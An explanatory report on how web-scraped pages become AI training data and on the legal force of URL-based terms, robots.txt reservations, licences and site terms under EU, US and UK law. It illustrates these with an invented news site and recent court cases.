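# Licence scope and consent for web-scraped AI training data: terms defined by URL path and where they fall short

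## How works on the web become training data, and what a URL identifies

AI developers train language and image models largely on text and pictures that automated programs copy from the public web. Many website owners now publish terms for that copying, often defined by web address. For example, a news site might prohibit training on anything under `/articles/`. Copyright instead protects works, such as an article, a photograph or a forum post, wherever a copy is stored. The same work can appear at a dozen addresses, and whoever runs a website often does not own everything on it. Terms defined by address therefore apply to a work only at the addresses they cover, and only if the person who wrote them had the right to set terms for that work.

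As an example, the invented site news.example has 1,000 pages in four sections, and its publisher knows what it wants to let AI developers do with each section.

| Path | Pages | Content | What the publisher wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/articles/` | 600 | its own reporting | to sell training rights |
| `/wire/` | 200 | reports it licenses from a news agency | no training |
| `/photos/` | 100 | pictures, whose files come from a second host, img.cdn.example | no training |
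| `/forum/` | 100 | posts by readers | no training |

That makes 600 pages for sale and 400 off limits. The publisher controls the site and its files, so it is the site operator for all 1,000 pages. It is not the rights holder for all of them, because the agency and the readers wrote much of the content.

### From page to model

Suppose a reporter at news.example writes about a fire in the harbour. Copyright covers the text as soon as the reporter writes it. The site's software then puts the text into an HTML page with a menu, a photograph and links to other stories. The page now contains at least two works, the text and the photograph, which may have different owners.

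A crawler, a program that fetches pages automatically and in bulk, requests each page much as a browser would and saves what the server sends back, making the first copy on the way to a model. Some developers run their own crawlers. Others start from the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that gives away more than 300 billion captured pages. Its latest crawl ran from 6 to 19 November 2026 and collected 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, according to Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The U.S. Copyright Office reports in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) that scraped collections, including Common Crawl's, made up 82% of the weighted training mix for OpenAI's GPT-3.

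The archive holds its own copy of each page it captures, so if news.example rewrites the harbour story or takes it down, the earlier capture remains. Stopping the crawling alone would have left old captures in circulation, which helps explain why US digital news publishers asked Common Crawl in June 2026 both to stop scraping and to delete its archive (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).

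The file type determines what a developer gets from the archive, according to Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024). WARC files hold the server's response along with its headers, the technical lines sent ahead of a page. WAT files hold metadata, such as those headers and the links on the page. WET files hold only the body text, without HTML code or images, which is convenient for training a language model. But if news.example had put its terms in a tag inside the page's HTML, the tag would be in the WARC file and missing from the WET file.

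The page's address survives the conversion to plain text. A sample text record from Common Crawl begins with a few header lines, including one with the address and one with the date and time of capture, followed by the page's text. Because the address is in the header, a developer who copies only the text loses it. This is the first point in the chain where the address can disappear.

The next stage turns the archive into a corpus, the collected, filtered and deduplicated data on which a developer trains a model. The U.S. Copyright Office divides this stage into filtering, cleaning and compiling. Filtering removes whole documents, such as explicit, low-quality or duplicate ones. If the harbour story reached the archive from two addresses, deduplication may keep only one copy. Any address kept in the corpus would then be that copy's, which may not be the address to which news.example attached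 its terms.

Cleaning removes "next" buttons, counters of likes and sometimes the name of the author or owner from documents. The same pass can also remove a document's web address. Meta told a California court that it had stripped copyright information from training data, along with other repetitive text, as a standard way to improve performance.

Compiling merges several datasets into one. The Pile, a dataset used to train several language models, combines text from 22 sources, including Wikipedia, whose text often carries an open licence, and Books3, a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source. Developers describe much of what they collect as "publicly available", but the Copyright Office points out that this does not mean "authorised". Once datasets are merged, anyone who wants to honour different terms for different material needs a label on every document.

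Training does not require the addresses of the pages in the corpus. The developer copies the corpus to fast storage, converts the text into tokens (numbers that stand for words or pieces of words) and feeds these to the model in batches. The model predicts each next token, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, so that the correct token becomes a little more likely. The model receives a page's address only if someone has written it into the text. The finished weights contain no list of sources, so the publisher of news.example cannot look up its site there.

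Developers make copies at nearly all of these steps. The Copyright Office counts the download, each transfer between storage systems, each change of format, each filtered subset, the copy on fast storage and the batches as copies. It is less certain whether a batch lasts long enough to count. One US appeals court treated software in a computer's memory as a copy because it stayed there long enough for a technician to diagnose errors. Another found no copy in a buffer that held each piece of a television stream for no more than 1.2 seconds.

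The weights are the most disputed case. Google told the office that a model contains no copy of its training data, and OpenAI described the weights as strings of numbers that reflect statistical relationships. The office sees "a strong argument" that a model does contain a copy when it can reproduce a training example that the user's prompt did not supply. Meta pointed to research that put memorisation in one language model at about 1%. This did not reassure the office, because that model's training data, the Pile, contained more than 200 million documents.

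All of this concerns US law and leaves aside defences such as fair use. For news.example, the early copies matter more than the argument over weights because nobody seriously disputes them. Deleting the harbour story after training does not help a developer, because in the office's view, discarding the data later does not affect the infringement analysis.

Image datasets, by contrast, often contain the web addresses of images but not the images themselves. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) examines one such dataset, CommonPool, which consists of 12.8 billion pairs of a caption and a web address. Its curators downloaded the images to filter them, then released only the captions, the addresses and some metadata. Everyone who wants to train on CommonPool therefore has to download new copies of the images, possibly years after the original crawl. Each address leads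 to the image file, not to the page on which the image appeared.

### What a URL identifies

The content at an address may disappear or change before those later downloads. Lee and colleagues count 9.8 million addresses from which a user could still download an image, out of 12.8 million in CommonPool's smallest release, so nearly a quarter had failed. Even a successful download may return a different picture from the original, because the owner of an address can replace what is there.

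A URL (uniform resource locator, the technical name for a web address) is an instruction for fetching something. Take `https://news.example/articles/harbour-fire?view=print`. It has four parts:

- The scheme, `https`, sets the method of communication.
- The host, `news.example`, gives the server to contact.
- The path, `/articles/harbour-fire`, goes to that server as a request for one particular item.
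- The query, everything after the question mark, adds details, here a wish for the printable layout.

A URL's path looks like a folder with a file in it, and on some sites it is. On many others, a program uses the path to assemble the page when it is requested, so the publisher can put anything under `/articles/`. The publisher could put an agency report there by mistake or a reader's letter there on purpose, and the URL would look like any other.

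Nothing in the URL describes the work. The same story is also available at the address without `?view=print`, and an editor may rewrite the story or change its photograph while the URL stays the same. A URL is like a library's shelf number, which gives a place where a librarian can put another book tomorrow, whereas an ISBN belongs to one edition of a book and is the same in every library. The archive's record is somewhat better because it adds the time of capture and so fixes what the server sent at that moment, but it does not establish who owned that content.

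The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), calls terms for AI training location-based if they depend on where content sits online and asset-based if they go with the content itself. The law firm D Young & Co, in *EUIPO's study on GenAI and copyright* (2025), explains that a location-based measure applies only to the copy at a given location, while an asset-based measure applies to every copy. The most common location-based tool is robots.txt, a file at the root of a website that lists which paths crawlers may fetch. Asset-based tools include metadata inside an image file and registries that recognise a work by a code computed from its content. Keller (2024), in *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers*, finds location-based terms simpler and cheaper for rights holders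 who run their own sites, but notes that only someone who controls the domain or URL can set them. A news agency whose reports appear under `news.example/wire/`, for example, cannot write a rule for that path because the publisher controls the site. Keller regards asset-based terms as impractical for text that first appears on the web. They suit pictures, recordings and e-books much better, because these circulate as separate files.

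### Licence, reservation, preference and terms of service

The words that news.example publishes can also be legally quite different things, even if they look alike on the screen.

With a licence, a rights holder permits, within stated limits, something that copyright would otherwise forbid. The publisher wants to sell a licence for `/articles/` that would let a developer copy 600 pages for training, perhaps for one model or for two years. A developer that goes beyond the limits is in the same position as one without a licence.

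A rights reservation, or opt-out, is a concept from EU law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains a general exception for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of text or data to find patterns. Keller argues that this exception covers AI training and that the EU's AI Act has since confirmed this. The exception does not apply to a work whose rights holder has expressly reserved the right, so the developer needs permission to use that work. For online content, the EUIPO explains in *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective*, the rights holder must make the reservation in an appropriate manner, which includes machine-readable means.

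A reservation removes the exception but does not grant permission to use the work. News.example should therefore reserve its rights in `/articles/` too, even though it wants developers to use those pages. Otherwise a developer in the EU could rely on Article 4 to train on them for free, and the publisher would have little to sell. The EUIPO similarly treats workable opt-outs as a precondition for direct licensing in the market as a whole.

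A usage preference is broader than a reservation, and its legal force is less certain. It is a machine-readable statement of how someone would like others to use content, for example "no training", and it need not refer to any particular law. The expression "AI preferences" comes from AIPREF, an Internet Engineering Task Force working group that is drafting a standard vocabulary for them. Keller (2026), an editor of that draft, notes in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies* that preferences go beyond reservations in two ways. People who hold content can express preferences even if they own no rights in it. Preferences are also meant for use worldwide, and countries have no common default on whether copyright restricts AI training, so the same preference may have legal effect in one country and none in another.

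Terms of service are the conditions that a site operator sets for using its site, usually written in prose on a separate page. Any force they have comes mainly from contract, so they can cover material in which the operator owns no copyright. The EUIPO lists website terms among the measures rights holders use to reserve their rights. Keller's 2024 brief excludes them because it covers only explicitly machine-readable opt-outs.

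One sentence can fall into several of these categories. Suppose news.example publishes the line "no AI training on anything under /wire/". In a machine-readable file, the line is a usage preference. It may also be a rights reservation if the agency has authorised the publisher to act for it. If the publisher repeats the line on its legal page, it becomes a term of service. It cannot be a licence because it doesn't give anyone permission to do anything.

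Lee and colleagues use "data consent" loosely, for any case in which a developer has obtained data in the way its host or owner specified in a licence, copyright notice or terms of service. The law uses "consent" more narrowly, and who gives it depends on the area of law. In copyright, consent comes from the rights holder, often a company that did not write the work, and covers acts such as copying. The rights holder can sell it for a fixed period. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, consent comes from the person the data describe. It must be freely given, specific and informed, and that person can withdraw it at any time. It is only one of several grounds on which a company may process personal data.

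Both kinds can apply to a single page. For example, a reader might describe a neighbour's illness in a post under `/forum/`. The reader owns the copyright and can license the post for training. The neighbour has no copyright in it, but the reader's licence does not settle whether a developer may process the neighbour's medical details.

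## Deciding whether permission is needed and what a website's statement does in law

A line such as "no AI training on anything under /wire/" has no fixed legal effect. Its effect depends on three questions, which lawyers take in order because an early answer can make the later ones irrelevant:

1. Does copyright restrict copying for training in the country where the copying happens?
2. If so, does an exception permit the copying anyway?
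3. If an exception applies, does the statement at the web address remove it? If not, does the statement bind the developer as a contract or a licence?

Suppose a developer copies the harbour story from news.example. If an exception permits the copying, the developer needs no licence, and the publisher's price for one hardly matters. Otherwise, the developer has to find somebody who can give permission. Publishers and developers argue mostly about whether an exception applies and who can give permission, because nearly everyone accepts that downloading a page makes a copy.

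Whether a developer needs permission, and what a website's statement does in law, depend on the country. A court normally applies the copyright law of the place where the copying happened, so if servers in Virginia and Frankfurt fetch the same page, the developer may need permission for one copy but not the other.

### The two EU exceptions

EU law gives rights holders control over reproduction, even when it is temporary or partial. The 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines broadly as "any automated analytical technique" for generating information from digital text and data. According to the European Copyright Society (2025), a group of legal scholars, one exception is for scientific research and the other is for any other purpose.

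Article 3, the research exception, lets research organisations (such as universities) and cultural heritage institutions (such as libraries) copy works they have lawful access to, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 7 makes contract terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable, so a university may mine a site for research even after agreeing to terms that forbid it.

Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies. It requires lawful access, lets the developer keep copies only as long as the mining requires, and does not apply where the rightsholder has reserved the right to mine the work. Article 7 does not protect the Article 4 exception from being overridden by contract, so a contract can also restrict commercial mining if the developer actually agreed to it.

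A "no training" rule at news.example can therefore stop a company but not a university doing its own research. Non-profits that collect data and give it to everyone are harder to classify. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion image addresses with captions, which companies have used to train image generators. LAION checked the captions by downloading the images and running a trained model on them. One of the images was a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from a stock photo site whose terms forbade automated access, and Kneschke sued over the download.

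The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 because it considered LAION a research organisation under the German version of Article 3. In December 2025 the Hamburg Higher Regional Court upheld the result and held that Article 4 also covered the download. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), an analysis from a European think tank, points out that the case did not concern training itself, since LAION fed the images to an existing model.

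Rights holders fear that companies will exploit the research exception by training on works that a non-profit has collected without regard to opt-outs. The developers reply that the exception covers only the research organisation's own copying, so a company that downloads images from LAION's list makes new copies and has to justify them under Article 4. This is legally sound, but it helps a rights holder only if the company checks for reservations again when it downloads.

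### Is training a form of mining?

Rights holders often argue that Article 4 does not cover generative AI. They say the legislators of 2019 had analysis in mind, such as searching research papers for a link between a gene and a disease, whereas a model that can write a news story has also learned from how reporters write and competes with them. Developers point to the words "any automated analytical technique" and to the EU's later AI Act, which connects Article 4 reservations with the duties of model providers.

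Courts have mostly sided with the developers. The Budapest Court of Appeal treated large-scale scraping and indexing as text and data mining, according to Mondaq's *AI and the Redefinition of Law in Code*. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court set a limit in a case that the German collecting society GEMA brought against OpenAI over song lyrics. It accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copying to prepare a corpus. But it held that lyrics a model has memorised and can output are copies inside the model, which the exception does not cover.

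*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the EU. Like Company runs Hungarian web portals and claims that Google used its articles to train Gemini, Google's chatbot, and to generate answers. The company relies on the press publishers' right, an EU right, separate from copyright, over the online use of press publications. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, notes that it does not claim copyright in the articles.

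In an opinion on 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general at the Court of Justice of the EU, advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training, according to the Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). The judges are free to reject his proposed solution. In his view, there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication anyway.

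Szpunar nevertheless addressed the hypothetical questions, taking the view that training involves reproduction and that the mining exception permits this as a rule. Szpunar also found that the three-step test does not change that result. Under this general limit, copyright exceptions may apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's interests. However, Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, calls some of the views on hypothetical questions provisional and reserves the right to refine them in later cases.

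The Court has not yet given judgment. If it follows the advice to treat the training questions as hypothetical, it too will leave them to a later case. Meanwhile, a company training in the EU can rely on Article 4 with fair confidence, at least for the copying before and during training. Whether the company needs permission from news.example then depends almost entirely on whether the site's reservation is valid.

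### "Machine-readable" as a legal test

Article 4(3), the paragraph on reservations, mentions "machine-readable means" for online content but does not define them. Recital 18, in the directive's explanatory preamble, gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples. The second example has caused much of the difficulty, since most site terms are prose for human readers. German law is worded more strictly, and a reservation for works available online is effective only in machine-readable form.

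National courts have reached different results:

| Court and date | Statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamburg Regional Court, September 2024 | ban on automated access in a photo site's terms | probably machine-readable, in a side remark |
| Amsterdam District Court, October 2024 | robots.txt naming only some AI crawlers | insufficient |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court, October 2025 | ban on scraping or data mining in an HTML policy page | can suffice |
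| Hamburg Higher Regional Court, December 2025 | the photo site's terms again | not machine-readable in 2021 |

The Amsterdam case, *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, concerned news monitoring rather than AI training. HowardsHome monitored news sites for its clients, and DPG Media, a large newspaper publisher, objected to the copying. The court did not require a particular technical standard, but it did require, as Open Future puts it, a reservation that automated systems can detect and process in practice. DPG's robots.txt blocked several AI crawlers by name but not the one HowardsHome used, so it contained no instruction for that crawler to follow.

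Publishers find this harsh, because no one can name a crawler they have never heard of, and a rule against all crawlers also shuts out search engines. A developer would reply that a file which blocks GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, and admits all others looks like a decision about OpenAI. The developer's argument fits the wording of Article 4(3) better, since the article asks for an express reservation, so News.example should not rely on a list of crawler names.

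The two Hamburg courts disagreed about whether a website can reserve its content from text and data mining in ordinary prose. The Regional Court thought that the photo site's terms could count because large language models can process ordinary text. On appeal, the higher court required that a program be able to interpret the words as well as capture them, so that an automated process leaves the reserved content alone. The judges based this on the aim, set out in the explanatory notes to the German law, of keeping mining automatic. The terms were also weak because they did not mention text and data mining, so a program would have had to infer that the ban on automated access included it.

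The higher court judged this by the technology available when LAION made its copy, in the second half of 2021, when tools that extract meaning from ordinary prose were not yet widespread. Open Future doubts that a court would decide the same way about copying in 2025. If that is right, the same sentence on a legal page may have had no effect on a copy made in 2021 but may bar one made in 2026. Developers who use old archives need the capture date to know which test applies.

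The Danish court went much further, accepting a ban stated on a publicly accessible policy page. In Open Future's reading, this amounts to treating anything public on the web as machine-readable. Mondaq attributes the split to different ideas of whether a reservation is, in law, a declaration to people or a protocol for machines.

Szpunar takes a position between them. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar's opinion names robots.txt as a usual way to opt out, and also mentions Google-Extended, the name a site can use to refuse training by Google. A reservation in the terms of use could also be enough if current crawlers reliably interpret it.

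Both sides can find support in the word "reliably". LAION argued in the Hamburg appeal that a program must be able to find, understand and classify a restriction without the risk of error. The scale of crawling supports this argument somewhat, since a program that misread the terms of one host in a hundred would get 412,000 hosts wrong in Common Crawl's latest crawl. Rights holders answer that companies which sell models for reading contracts can hardly say that their crawlers are unable to read a legal page. That answer seems good for a clear sentence such as "we reserve all rights to text and data mining", but weaker for a scraping clause in the middle of ten pages of general conditions.

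Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard *Kneschke v LAION* on 3 September 2026, and press reports say it will give judgment on 17 December. The court could settle what "machine-readable" means in German law, or decide the case on the research exception and leave that question open.

### What the AI Act and the Code of Practice add

Article 4 determines whether a particular copy infringes. The AI Act adds a general duty for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU. Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the Act has required them to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations made under Article 4(3), including through state-of-the-art technology.

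Recital 106 of the Act extends this policy duty to models trained abroad, so that no provider gains an advantage from laxer rules elsewhere. Rights holders take this to mean that EU opt-outs apply to crawlers in Virginia. Developers reply that a recital cannot turn lawful copying in another country into infringement. Both can be partly right, because a provider might breach its duty under the AI Act without infringing copyright in the EU.

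The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from 2025, describes how a provider can meet the duty. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In Measure 1.3, signatories commit to respecting reservations by using crawlers that read and follow robots.txt. They also commit to identifying and complying with other suitable machine-readable protocols that either have been adopted by a standards organisation or are state of the art, technically workable, widely used and "generally agreed" through discussions at EU level.

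These commitments do not define a valid reservation. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), an earlier version of the Code, expressly preserved the right to reserve works in any appropriate manner. A court could therefore find that a signatory followed every protocol in the Code and still copied a reserved work. A signatory must also obey a robots.txt rule even if a court would not regard the rule as a reservation, for example because the person who wrote it owned no rights in the pages.

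The European Commission consulted the public on protocols for machine-readable copyright opt-outs from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, according to CADE's *Commission opens consultation on machine-readable copyright opt-out protocols under the AI Act*. After the discussions, it plans to publish a list of generally agreed protocols and review it at least every two years, according to Boek9's *Consultatie EC over protocollen rechtenvoorbehoud op tekst-datamining onder AI-wet en GPAI-gedragscode*.

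The list does not seem to have appeared yet. Participants at the first workshop, in June 2026, disagreed so much that the Commission delayed the second, according to the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a tech industry commentary. In October, *Key Issues* (2026) by Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the licences, still found "no agreed standard" and proposed an EU registry of opt-outs.

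The Disruptive Competition Project wants robots.txt to remain the only required tool until an international standards body improves it. It objects that several protocols can give a crawler contradictory instructions, such as a general reservation in one file and permission for GPTBot in another. It also complains that the Commission kept technology trade associations out of the workshops. Many rights holders want more protocols on the list, because robots.txt does not help a photographer whose pictures appear on other people's sites.

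In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, Biga (2026) prefers the EU's opt-out to a duty to license everything, but argues that the opt-out works only with clear criteria for a valid reservation and standard, machine-readable ways to express one. Creative Commons, whose interests are quite different, makes much the same complaint about standards.

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each undertook to honour a shared robots.txt entry for AI training, from a draft by Kevin Kelley of Anthropic. *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) explains that a site writes a group of rules under the name `__usage_ai-training`, and that an existing group for all crawlers never counts as a training preference. This would ease the problem DPG Media had, since a publisher could address training without naming each crawler. The entry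 would probably also pass the Hamburg test, because a program can act on it without interpreting prose. But OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary, and none of the three companies had started honouring the signal when they announced it.

A training signal also does not settle what a chatbot may do with a page it fetches to answer a user's question. Most of Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* is about this. Szpunar considers that such an answer can infringe the press publishers' right when the chatbot got around a technical barrier such as a paywall, or when the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Facts remain free to use. Like Company's own example, a summary of a singer's plan to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, probably does not meet the test for infringement.

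Rijo reports that Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers implicitly license articles they leave freely accessible. On this view, silence is not a licence, which matters beyond chatbots. If news.example publishes no terms, a company in the EU may still train on its pages, but it must rely on Article 4 and stay within its limits, because it does not have the publisher's permission.

### Fair use in the United States

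American law has no general exception for text and data mining and no opt-out. A developer who copies without permission usually relies on fair use, a defence that courts decide case by case. Courts weigh the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work. A publisher cannot remove the defence by posting a statement on a website. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts this general defence with the EU's specific exceptions for mining.

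Three judges in US federal trial courts ruled in 2025 on whether AI training was fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence*, a Delaware court rejected the fair use defence. Ross had trained a competing legal search tool on headnotes from Thomson Reuters's Westlaw database, which are short summaries of legal points. The tool was not generative, so the ruling is of limited use to developers of language models.

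Two judges in California ruled on training AI with books within days of each other in June. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training on books was highly transformative and a fair use, but he treated the source of the copies separately and did not excuse Anthropic's permanent library of pirated books. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which ended the case before an appeals court could review the ruling on training. In *Kadrey v Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. Chhabria thought training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

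Developers stress that both rulings on generative models accepted the training itself. Rights holders stress Ross's defeat, the money Anthropic owed for piracy, and Chhabria's invitation to future plaintiffs to bring better evidence. A news publisher may be better able to provide that evidence than a novelist was, because readers can replace today's article with a chatbot's version within minutes.

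At the end of 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether training is fair use. The Third Circuit heard argument in the Ross case that December, so anyone relying on these rulings should check that appeal first. The Third Circuit's decisions bind trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but courts in California and New York may rule differently.

For news.example, the value of a licence limited to `/articles/` depends on whether training is fair use. If it is, a developer needs no permission for any of the 1,000 pages, and the limit to 600 has no effect. If it is not, the developer needs permission for all 1,000, and the licence gives it for 600. The Creative Commons licences likewise state that a user need not comply with them where an exception to copyright applies.

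A licence offer can still influence the fair use decision through the fourth factor, because the publisher can cite it as proof that developers could have paid. Both California judges refused to count lost fees for training licences, because any fair use deprives the owner of a fee they would have liked to charge. The U.S. Copyright Office views such evidence more favourably where a working licensing market exists. So an offer for `/articles/` may help the publisher in court even against a developer who never accepted it.

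### Licence conditions and promises

The terms of any licence a developer needs are either conditions or promises. A condition limits the permission, so copying that breaches it can infringe copyright. A promise is an ordinary contractual duty, so breaking it gives the publisher a contract claim but leaves the permission in place, at least until the publisher ends the licence.

The leading case on conditions, *Jacobsen v Katzer* (2008), concerned software for model railways. Robert Jacobsen's open-source project offered its files for free under a licence that required users to credit the authors and describe their changes. Matthew Katzer's company used files in a commercial product without doing so. The trial court treated this as only a breach of contract. The Federal Circuit, an appeals court, disagreed. It held that the terms were conditions on the permission to copy, even though the files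 were free, because the licence allowed copying "provided that" users met them.

In *MDY v Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held that breaching a licence infringes copyright only if the conduct exceeds the licence and also touches an exclusive right of copyright, such as copying. MDY sold a program that played the online game *World of Warcraft* on users' behalf, and Blizzard's terms banned such programs. The court classed the ban as a promise, and a player who used the program broke the rules of the game without infringing any exclusive right. Without this requirement, a software company could turn any behaviour it disliked into copyright infringement.

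In a licence from news.example, the terms might fall out as follows:

| Term | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "You may copy pages under /articles/ for training" | limit of the licence | copying a page under `/wire/` has no permission |
| "provided that you train only one model" | condition | training a second model requires further copying |
| "You will report each quarter which pages you used" | promise | a missing report copies nothing |
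| "provided that the model never criticises news.example" | promise at most | criticism is not an exclusive right of copyright |

Copyright infringement gives the publisher stronger remedies than breach of contract. A court may order the developer to stop and, if the owner registered the work in time, award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. A publisher suing for breach of contract normally recovers losses it can prove. Copyright also binds people who have no contract with the publisher. If a developer passes its copy of `/articles/` to another company, the publisher can still sue that company for copying, unless the copying is fair use.

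Rights holders want every important term to be a condition, while developers prefer promises, so that a late report does not make a model unlawful. The Ninth Circuit favours reading a term as a promise when the wording is unclear. A publisher who cares about a limit to certain URL paths should therefore put it in the sentence that grants the permission.

### Site terms and robots.txt in American courts

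Most crawlers have no signed licence, so the publisher may turn to its terms of service. These bind a developer only if it agreed to them, and a crawler collects pages without clicking "I accept". In *Register.com v Verio* (2004), an appeals court enforced terms against Verio, which sent automated queries to Register.com's database every day. The terms came with every answer, and Verio admitted knowing them. In *Nguyen v Barnes & Noble* (2014), by contrast, a link to the terms on every page was not enough to bind a customer who had no other notice of them.

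News.example would therefore do better to send its terms to a developer and keep proof that the developer's crawler returned afterwards. The wording of those terms also matters. In *Meta v Bright Data* (2024), a California court held that Meta's terms did not forbid a data company from collecting public pages while logged out.

US federal copyright law may override even a valid contract (pre-emption). In *X Corp v Bright Data* (2024), the social network X tried to enforce its ban on scraping. Users own their posts and X has only a non-exclusive licence, so X could not have sued under copyright law to stop anyone copying them. Judge Alsup held that X was trying to gain that power through its terms of service. X could then have blocked copying that users might welcome or that fair use might allow, in effect running a private copyright system alongside the one Congress made.

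Publishers can distinguish the case because they own much of what they publish. They also cite *ProCD v Zeidenberg* (1996), in which an appeals court enforced a software licence because a contract, unlike copyright, binds only its parties. Developers cite *ML Genius v Google* (2022), in which the appeals court in New York rejected a contract claim over copied song lyrics because it was too close to a copyright claim. News.example can use the ownership argument for `/articles/`. Readers own the posts in `/forum/`, so there its position is nearly the same as X's.

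Ziff Davis, the publisher of sites such as Mashable and CNET, argued that OpenAI's crawlers violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) by ignoring robots.txt. That section forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. A New York federal court dismissed the claim in December 2025, comparing the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor must apply information, a process or a treatment, with the owner's authority, to get in. Robots.txt requires none of these, and the server still sends the page to a crawler that ignores the file.

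The court's reading fits the statute better than the publishers' does. Publishers may object that robots.txt has controlled crawlers for decades and that OpenAI itself tells sites to use it, but developers can answer that crawlers have always been free to ignore it. The ruling still leaves publishers a remedy, because a login, a paywall or a server that refuses certain crawlers is more likely to count as an access control. It also left the separate claims about copying in place. Ignoring a line in robots.txt may therefore matter little in New York, although the same line could remove the developer's only copyright exception in Frankfurt.

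### The United Kingdom

The UK has an exception for text and data analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A company that copies works there to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, even if the website carries no reservation. In December 2024 the government proposed a broader exception with an opt-out, similar to Article 4. Most respondents wanted licences to be required in all cases.

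In March 2026 the UK government published a report on copyright and AI that Parliament had required. The government no longer preferred the opt-out model, and the report left the law unchanged. Rights holders take this as confirmation that commercial training requires a licence. Developers can reply that they may train a model in another country and then bring it to Britain.

*Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) gave that reply some support. During the trial, Getty, a picture agency, dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in the UK. The High Court then held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty obtained permission to appeal on this point. The ruling is hard to reconcile with the Munich court's view of memorised lyrics, though the two courts considered different evidence and statutes.

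### The rule for /wire/

In this example, the news agency has authorised the publisher to reserve the agency's rights in the reports under `/wire/`, and a company copies the pages in Frankfurt to train a commercial model. Article 4 permits the copying unless the reservation is valid.

If the publisher writes `Disallow: /wire/` in robots.txt for all crawlers, a signatory of the Code must not crawl those pages. A court following Szpunar would probably also accept the line as a reservation, though a developer could object that a ban on fetching pages does not expressly mention mining. If the file names only GPTBot, the Amsterdam decision favours every other company. If the rule appears only on the legal page, the outcome depends on the court and on what crawlers could interpret at the time of copying. The publisher should therefore state the rule in both robots.txt and the legal page, and mention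 text and data mining by name on the legal page. If the reservation is valid, the company needs the agency's permission, but a university that copies the same pages for its own research does not.

If the company copies the pages in California, the agency can sue for infringement with or without the rule, and the company can argue fair use, which the rule does not remove. The company has no licence to breach. The rule binds the company as a term of service only if the company knew of it and agreed to it. Even then, the publisher risks the result in *X Corp*, because it would be using its terms to stop people from copying works that belong to someone else. If other courts follow the Ziff Davis ruling, ignoring robots.txt does not violate section 1201. The agency would also have a claim under that section if the publisher moved the reports behind a login and the company broke through it.

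## Finding out who may set terms for the content at an address

Anyone who can edit the files on a server can publish terms for every page on it, whether or not they own the content. The web editor of news.example could offer the reports under `/wire/` for sale, although they belong to the agency. Many creators, by contrast, own works but control no website. González Otero, in *AI and copyright*, points out that some works circulate as files sent by email, where robots.txt is irrelevant.

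Opt-out tools tend to ignore the difference between content a site operator owns and content that others own. SPIR (2026), a Czech internet industry association, has a standard for site operators who do not want their own protected content used for training. Under it, they add a group with the line `Disallow: /` to robots.txt, and that line covers all content on the site. An operator that owns the content on 600 of its site's 1,000 pages therefore applies the opt-out to all 1,000.

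A developer can accept an operator's refusal on little evidence that the operator has authority over the content, but should ask for more before relying on a licence. If the refusal was unauthorised, the developer has missed some pages that it might lawfully have used. Relying on an unauthorised licence leaves it with copies that the real owner never allowed. In the United States, good faith may reduce the damages but does not excuse the infringement.

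### Staff, freelancers, agencies and readers

| Content | Who can reserve rights | Who can license training | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reporting | publisher | publisher | standard employment contract |
| Freelance work, rights kept | freelancer, or publisher with authority | freelancer | freelance contract |
| Agency reports and pictures | agency, or publisher with authority | agency, if its own contracts allow | written confirmation from the agency |
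| Readers' posts | reader, or site with authority | reader, or site if its terms let it sublicense | terms in force when the reader posted |
| Quoted or embedded material | owner of that material | the same owner | source and licence of each item |
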